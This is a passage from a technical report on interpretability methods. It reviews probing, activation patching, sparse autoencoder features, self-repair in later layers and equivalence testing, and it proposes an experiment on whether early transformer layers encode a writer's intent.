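The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which processes patches of an image instead of tokens of text, to count between one and ten black shapes on a plain background. It learned to do this perfectly. The model computes its answer from an extra position called the CLS token, which collects information from the image patches.

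In one experiment, Huang and Chang used a donor image with two shapes and a recipient image with only one of them. They copied the activation at the shared shape from the donor to the recipient. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, even though the patch didn't add a shape to the recipient. Patching in the opposite direction changed the answer from two to one. The activation at a single shape must therefore have carried some information about the rest of the image.

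Probes recovered little information about the count from the shapes' positions in the middle layers, even though patching those activations changed the answer. Probe accuracy at these positions passed 90 percent only in the final layers, where patching no longer had an effect. At the CLS token, probe accuracy passed 90 percent by the middle layers, but patching the token changed the answer only near the end of the network.

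Part of the mismatch may arise because the two methods had different tasks. The probe had to choose among ten counts using one randomly chosen shape from each image, whereas the patch only had to move the model from one particular answer to another. An activation that encoded "there is another shape here" could be enough for the patch but not for the probe. Huang and Chang's other examples fit this explanation. When the donor had three shapes and the recipient had one, patching the shared shape at layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) raised the answer only to two.

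In this model's early layers, by contrast, copying a shape over an empty patch changed the count, although probes could not decode the total. As with "bomb" and "pie", this intervention is close to editing the input, so its effect doesn't show that early layers encode the count.

Huang and Chang checked the general pattern on 20 pairs of images in one small model, in which every position can attend to every other. Language models may differ, but the result shows that a failed probe is limited as evidence in the same way as a null patch. If a probe for intent scores near chance at layer 3 of 32, the layer may still hold something the model later uses to work out the intent.

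### Input features and output features

Early activations may also be readable but hard to steer with because many of their components represent the text so far rather than push the model towards particular next words. The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which Long and colleagues also used. A feature learned by a sparse autoencoder is a direction in the model's activations, whereas elsewhere in this report "feature" means a property of the text.

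Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sorted such directions by their roles. For each one, they listed the 20 tokens it would favour most if the model converted it straight into a prediction. They then computed two scores:

input score = share of the tokens that activate the direction most strongly that are on its list

output score = *P* after amplifying the direction − *P* before

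*P* is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, multiplied by (1 − that token's rank / vocabulary size). To measure it, they strongly amplified each direction while the model processed the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random directions from every layer of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B and the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, directions tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few directions scored high on both.

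An example from Arad and colleagues shows how a direction with a low output score can still strongly affect the output. A direction from layer 8, in the first third of either model, responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. When they amplified it strongly, the model repeatedly produced "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. The output score didn't reflect this because "school" was not among the tokens it measured. A patching experiment that tracks only two possible answers can miss an early layer's effect in the same way.

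A high input score means that a direction responds to particular tokens, so high scores in early layers fit the view that these layers encode only surface features. But the scores only pick out directions that match a short list of tokens. A direction for "the writer wants encouragement" might respond to many different phrasings without favouring any particular word, and it would then score low on both measures. We can therefore conclude from the scores that token detectors are common in early layers, but not that these layers contain nothing else.

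Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, found a similar division without running any text through the models. They compared each learned direction with two sets of the model's weights. The weights that turn tokens into vectors indicate which tokens the direction detects, and the weights that turn vectors into predictions indicate which tokens it promotes. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, directions that clearly detected a group of related tokens were very common in the first layers and nearly absent after the first third. Directions that clearly promoted such a group were nearly absent at first but made up more than half of all directions at the final layer.

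The Gemma-2 models did not show this division. Directions tied to a group of tokens were common in both early and late layers and rarer in between, whichever set of weights Liu and Deng used. Gemma-2 uses the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, so a direction that detects a token also looks as if it promotes it. The model's design therefore partly determines how sharply input and output roles appear to separate with depth.

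Liu and Deng call these token-related directions "semantic", but their criteria favour groups of tokens with similar spelling, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". Many of the directions would count as surface features under the definitions used here, so the study can't show that early layers of Llama encode meaning.

Liu and Deng's study does show how early input features could influence the model without promoting any word. The next layer's weights determine how strongly a direction affects where attention goes. At layer 4 of Llama, directions that detect tokens tended to have larger attention scores than the others. In all three of their models, Liu and Deng also removed individual directions that they had identified from the weights as important for attention. This changed the next layer's attention far more than removing comparison directions of similar size. An early direction can therefore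 affect which words later layers combine, and a measure based on the tokens it promotes would miss this effect.

### The directions behind a truth probe

A probe's direction can be a mixture of components, only some of which affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, decomposed a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer incorrectly, as in Long and colleagues' experiments. A sparse autoencoder divided the activations at layer 20 of 42 into 16,384 learned directions.

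The researchers ranked these directions once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 appeared in both rankings, though chance would have produced fewer than one. They then removed sets of directions and counted how often the answer changed. These are averages over five runs, with 16 directions in each set:

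| Directions removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| Most sensitive for the answer | 5.4 |
| Chosen by alignment and activation strength | 17.6 |
| Random | 0.8 |

Removing 54 of the directions that were high in both rankings, instead of 16, changed 27 percent of answers in one test. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 percent. The probe had therefore found information that the model used, so the paper's title is too broad for its result. The probe's weights alone failed to identify the influential components because they don't reflect how strongly each component is active, and removing a rarely active component changes little.

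In a test with 800 statements, removing the shared directions changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The model did not become more accurate, so the removed directions seem to support the answer "True" rather than honesty or deception in general.

Layer 20 is almost halfway through the model, and Tiwari and colleagues did not test any early layers. But an experiment on an early layer could go wrong in the same way. A researcher who removed only the components most aligned with a probe might see little change in the output, even if removing the probe's whole direction would have changed many answers.

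## How a real effect can be missed, and how to test for absence

A researcher can patch an early layer correctly, see no change in the output, and still be wrong to conclude that the model doesn't use the information there. Networks can mask the effect of an intervention in several ways, and small experiments can miss real effects.

### Compensation by later components

The first evidence of self-repair came from ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, an average, or the output from another prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one layer's attention or perceptron at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences. They compared each component's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the preferred token's logit, with the drop in that logit after ablation. They expected the drop to be at least as large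 as the direct effect, because ablation also disturbs later components, but in most layers it was smaller. For example, when they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed more and made up part of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads in several model families. They measured it as:

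self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Possibly 30 percent of the repair came from normalization, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Ablating a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what is left.

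Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in McGrath and colleagues' study at about 70 percent and argue that the remaining 30 percent is usually still visible. That is true of large effects, but a patching effect of 0.2 would shrink to 0.06, which a small experiment could easily miss.

Compensation can also hide several components at once. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the heads in GPT-2 small that complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name. Removing the three main heads lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their normal outputs as well lowered the difference by another 0.57.

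To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablated every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at picking out the eight known backups, while the best ranking based on the intact model alone scored 0.665. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking scored only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular.

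Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after damage. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set those neurons to values between their normal one (λ = 1) and the one they take for the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured what later components contributed to the verdict. A component that switched on only after damage would contribute a constant amount and then jump. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

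contribution = own part + γλ

When γ is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the undamaged model, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights. One neuron in layer 38 of the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B-it went from −2.1 to +3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from 0, and 52 of these were counterweights. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the changes they checked.

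The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Gong and colleagues' backups already contributed 0.57 before any damage, and their response grew gradually as more main heads were missing, as expected of a standing counterweight. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three didn't follow it. Most of the evidence also comes from one true-or-false task and from components chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. Much apparent repair seems likely to be a standing counterweight, though perhaps not all of it.

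Either way, the output changes less than you would expect from the component's own contribution. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a patching effect also includes interactions with the state of other components, which can make a component look more important than it is or hide it.

It is less clear how strongly models compensate for changes in early layers. The best-documented cases involve middle and late layers. Rushing and Nanda's formula also relies on direct effects, which leave out most of what an early component does because it acts mainly through later layers.

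### Overwriting by the next layers

Later layers can also erase a patch. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, measured this in a 12-layer vision transformer trained to classify images. Linear probes at each layer estimated how far away each part of a scene was. For 20 pairs of images with very different distances, Sanghavi copied only the component along the probe's direction from one image to the other, leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged. These are the percentages of the change that probes on later layers still detected:

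| Patched layer | One layer later | Two layers later | At layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 53.5 | 32.3 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 76.4 | 39.9 | 18.1 |

Sanghavi concludes that the model partly recomputes distance at each layer. A researcher who patched layer 1 and looked only at layer 12 would have found almost no effect.

However, the layer-1 direction may have carried little information about distance to begin with. The probes' average error was 1.13 metres before the first layer and 1.08 metres at layer 3, compared with 0.88 metres at layer 8. Each later probe also reads its own direction, so information that moved to a different direction would count as lost. Because Sanghavi measured the effect on probes, the results don't show how much the patches changed the model's classifications.

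During normal processing, a language model's layers also often partly cancel what the previous layer added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2. If the two contributions are equal in magnitude, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts this cancellation to the strength of the previous layer's contribution, so it may partly cancel a patched contribution too.

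The correction was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, which include all the early ones. It was absent from GPT-2, where much of the evidence on self-repair comes from.

Later layers can also overwrite some directions more than others. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered a model at layer 24 along a direction that separates texts in its training data from other texts. Only 5 percent of the added component remained at the final layer, compared with 75 percent for random directions. Steering experiments often use random directions as a control, but with a gap this large, that comparison would make a real feature look weaker than it is.

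### Information in many directions

Removing a probe's direction doesn't necessarily remove the information the probe read. Jiang checked this by training a new probe after each removal. In 58 of 60 training runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original.

In one of Jiang's examples, a 4-layer transformer learned to track nesting depth in a string of brackets, and a probe on its first layer recovered the depth perfectly. Removing the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy by almost a third, yet a new probe still recovered the depth perfectly. Removing 32 of the layer's 128 directions, chosen by repeated probing, eliminated 83 percent of the model's advantage over guessing, while removing 32 random directions eliminated 4 percent. Removing a single direction had therefore greatly understated how much the model relied on this information, and in Jiang's parity tests,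 described earlier, it had hidden the reliance almost completely.

Complete removal is harder in larger models. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, removing 256 directions eliminated 71 percent of the model's advantage on the parity task. But in most of Jiang's runs on pretrained models, a new probe could still read the property at that point.

### States the model would not produce

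A patch can put a model into a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle of radius *r* that contains all the normal states. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the circle, about 1.41*r* from the centre.

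A patched state that differs from normal states may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it may also make those layers behave in ways they normally wouldn't. Grant and colleagues built a small three-class network in which a patch moved a state from class B to class A, as intended, when a second input was below 0.75. Above 0.75, the network's output was class C, although normal states never led to class C while that input was below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would have missed this side effect.

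Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. On simulated data, Grant and colleagues compared two methods of finding what to patch, a standard one and one that keeps patched states close to normal ones. Both produced the intended answer more than 99 percent of the time, but patched states were a distance of 0.032 from normal states with the standard method and 0.007 with the other. They recommend reporting this distance and repeating interventions in different contexts.

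### How small an effect the sample can rule out

Suppose a researcher patches an early layer in 60 independent trials and the model's answer never changes. If the patch really changed a proportion *p* of answers, the chance of seeing no changes would be (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at one-sided 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

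The patch could therefore still change up to about 4.9 percent of answers. The limit depends heavily on the number of trials:

| Trials with no change | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Sixty replies to the same few prompts would rule out less than this, because they aren't independent.

An experiment can show that an effect is smaller than some amount, but not that it is exactly 0. A researcher who claims an effect is absent therefore needs to state the smallest effect of interest, and should choose it before seeing the results. Failing to find a significant effect isn't enough, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real one.

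An equivalence test presumes that an effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. If the smallest patching effect of interest is 0.1, the researcher concludes that the effect is negligible only if its whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. Marín's patches in the middle layers of LLaMA-2 had a mean effect of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.97. With 300 questions, the interval would run from just below −0.10 to about 0.08, so the result would narrowly fail the test. Even passing the test would show only that the average effect is negligible, and the average can be near 0 when large effects in opposite directions cancel out.

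### A test for one intent in one layer

A test of whether an early layer, such as layer 5 of 32, encodes only surface features needs to look for a particular non-surface feature, such as whether a writer wants praise or criticism.

The prompts must not give the intent away through their wording, as "Be kind" and "Be blunt" do. One solution is to describe what two people like and then name the writer, as in "Kim likes praise and Lee likes criticism. Kim writes: my bat house is done." Swapping the likes, the writer or both gives four messages:

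| | Kim writes | Lee writes |
|---|---|---|
| Kim likes praise, Lee likes criticism | Wants praise | Wants criticism |
| Kim likes criticism, Lee likes praise | Wants criticism | Wants praise |

Each word appears equally often at each position for both intents, so a classifier that uses only word counts can't do better than chance. The researcher would write many such sets with different names, objects and ways of describing praise and criticism, and hold some out for testing.

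The first sentence comes before the writer's name, so its vectors can't encode the writer's intent. If layer 5 encodes the intent, it must do so at the writer's name or later.

Suppose the recipient is the message in which Kim likes praise and Kim writes. The researcher patches layer 5 at every position from the writer's name onward, using each of the other three messages as a donor. If those vectors pass on only the writer's name, later layers will look up that person's preference in the recipient's first sentence. If they pass on the intent, the reply should follow the donor's intent:

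| Donor | Reply if layer 5 passes on only the name | Reply if it passes on the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Same likes, Lee writes | Critical | Critical |
| Swapped likes, Lee writes | Critical | Warm |
| Swapped likes, Kim writes | Warm | Critical |

The surface account therefore predicts a change with one donor and no change with another, so testing it doesn't depend on a null result alone. The donor with the same likes is a check on the code, because its patch covers every position where the two runs differ and so must have an effect of exactly 1. Patching all positions from any donor must also reproduce that donor's output.

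The researcher should also measure how far the layer 5 vectors of the donor in which the likes are swapped and Kim writes are from the recipient's. The patched tokens are the same in both messages, so any difference comes from attention to the first sentence. If the vectors are nearly identical, the patch changes almost nothing and is hardly a test, so the evidence must come from a probe. The researcher should then patch single positions to see where any effect arises, and patch the same donor at a late layer where doing so is known to change the reply. If the late patch doesn't change the reply either, the null result at layer 5 is little evidence that the effect is absent.

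Later layers might work out the intent again from the recipient's first sentence and overwrite a version that was already present at layer 5. To check, the researcher can stop all later positions, including the reply, from attending to that sentence in the layers after layer 5. If the replies still follow the writer's intent, later positions already held either the intent or the information needed to infer it by layer 5.

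Every patch should also run in the opposite direction, from messages that want praise into messages that want criticism, since an AND or OR gate can hide an effect in one direction. Dai and colleagues' study shows how two-way patching can give a clearer answer than a null result. They wanted to find where reinforcement learning had made the 32-layer Tulu2-7B respond differently to mathematics problems from its training data. They exchanged activations between the base model and the trained model, and calculated how much of the full training effect each patched model showed:

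difference = share in the base model with trained activations − share in the trained model with base activations

A value near 1 means that the effect was already present at the patched layer, and a value near −1 means that it arose later. These are the confidence intervals:

| Layer | Olympiad problems | AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1.20 to −0.63 | −1.41 to −0.48 |
| 20 | 0.31 to 0.93 | −3.04 to 0.59 |

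At layer 8, both intervals are entirely below 0, which is positive evidence that the effect arises later. At layer 20, the interval for AIME, a mathematics competition, is too wide to be useful because it was calculated by dividing by the full effect, which was close to 0. The Kim and Lee test would have the same problem with the donor that shares the recipient's intent, so the researcher should divide every change by the gap between messages whose writers want praise and messages whose writers want criticism.

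Even these clear results don't show that layer 8 holds no trace of the training. For the AIME problems, the researchers measured how training changed the amount of information about the correct next token that a linear probe could read from that layer. The change was slightly higher for problems from the training data than for the others, by 0.007 to 0.036 nats (a unit of information).

The Kim and Lee test therefore needs a probe as well. The probe should be linear, take as input exactly the vectors that the patches replace, and be tested on names and phrasings that were not in its training data. If it clearly beats guessing, layer 5 encodes more than surface features, in the sense that a probe can decode the additional information, whatever the patching results. The researcher can then remove the probe's directions from the vectors, train a new probe, and repeat until no probe succeeds.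 To test whether the model relies on the information, the researcher can compare its replies after this removal with its replies after removing the same number of random directions.

A change might also appear in only some outputs, so the researcher should measure the logit difference at the first token, score complete replies for praise and criticism, and separately ask the model what the writer wants. Some patched runs combine a first sentence with later vectors from a message that contradicts it, so it is also worth reporting how far the patched states are from normal ones.

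The last step is the equivalence test. For the donor in which the likes are swapped and Kim writes, the 90 percent interval should lie within ±0.1 for every position, direction and output. Because a claim of absence requires all of these tests to pass, running many of them doesn't make a false claim more likely. The probe's accuracy also needs a limit, such as 55 percent. If the probe scored exactly 50 percent on 1,000 independent test messages, the upper 95 percent confidence bound would be about 52.6 percent, which is below that limit.

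### What the test would leave open

Passing every part of this test would rule out only an effect above a stated size, for one intent in one layer of one model. The strong claim is that early layers encode no syntactic, semantic or intent-related features at all, and no list of tests can cover every such feature. The Kim and Lee messages also require the model to connect a name with a preference. A model might need ten layers to do that and still represent a plain request for kindness by layer 3.

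A positive result could also be ambiguous. Attention might only have copied the word "praise" to the writer's name, as with "bomb" in the refusal experiments. Testing the probe on new phrasings helps, but the probe might still succeed just because "praise" and "compliments" have similar vectors.

A nonlinear probe might find an intent that the linear one missed, but it could also be computing that intent itself by combining the name and the likes. Compensation is also hard to rule out. Early layers affect the output mainly through later ones, so holding all later components at their normal outputs would remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Holding them fixed a few at a time can reveal individual backup components, but not compensation spread thinly across many.
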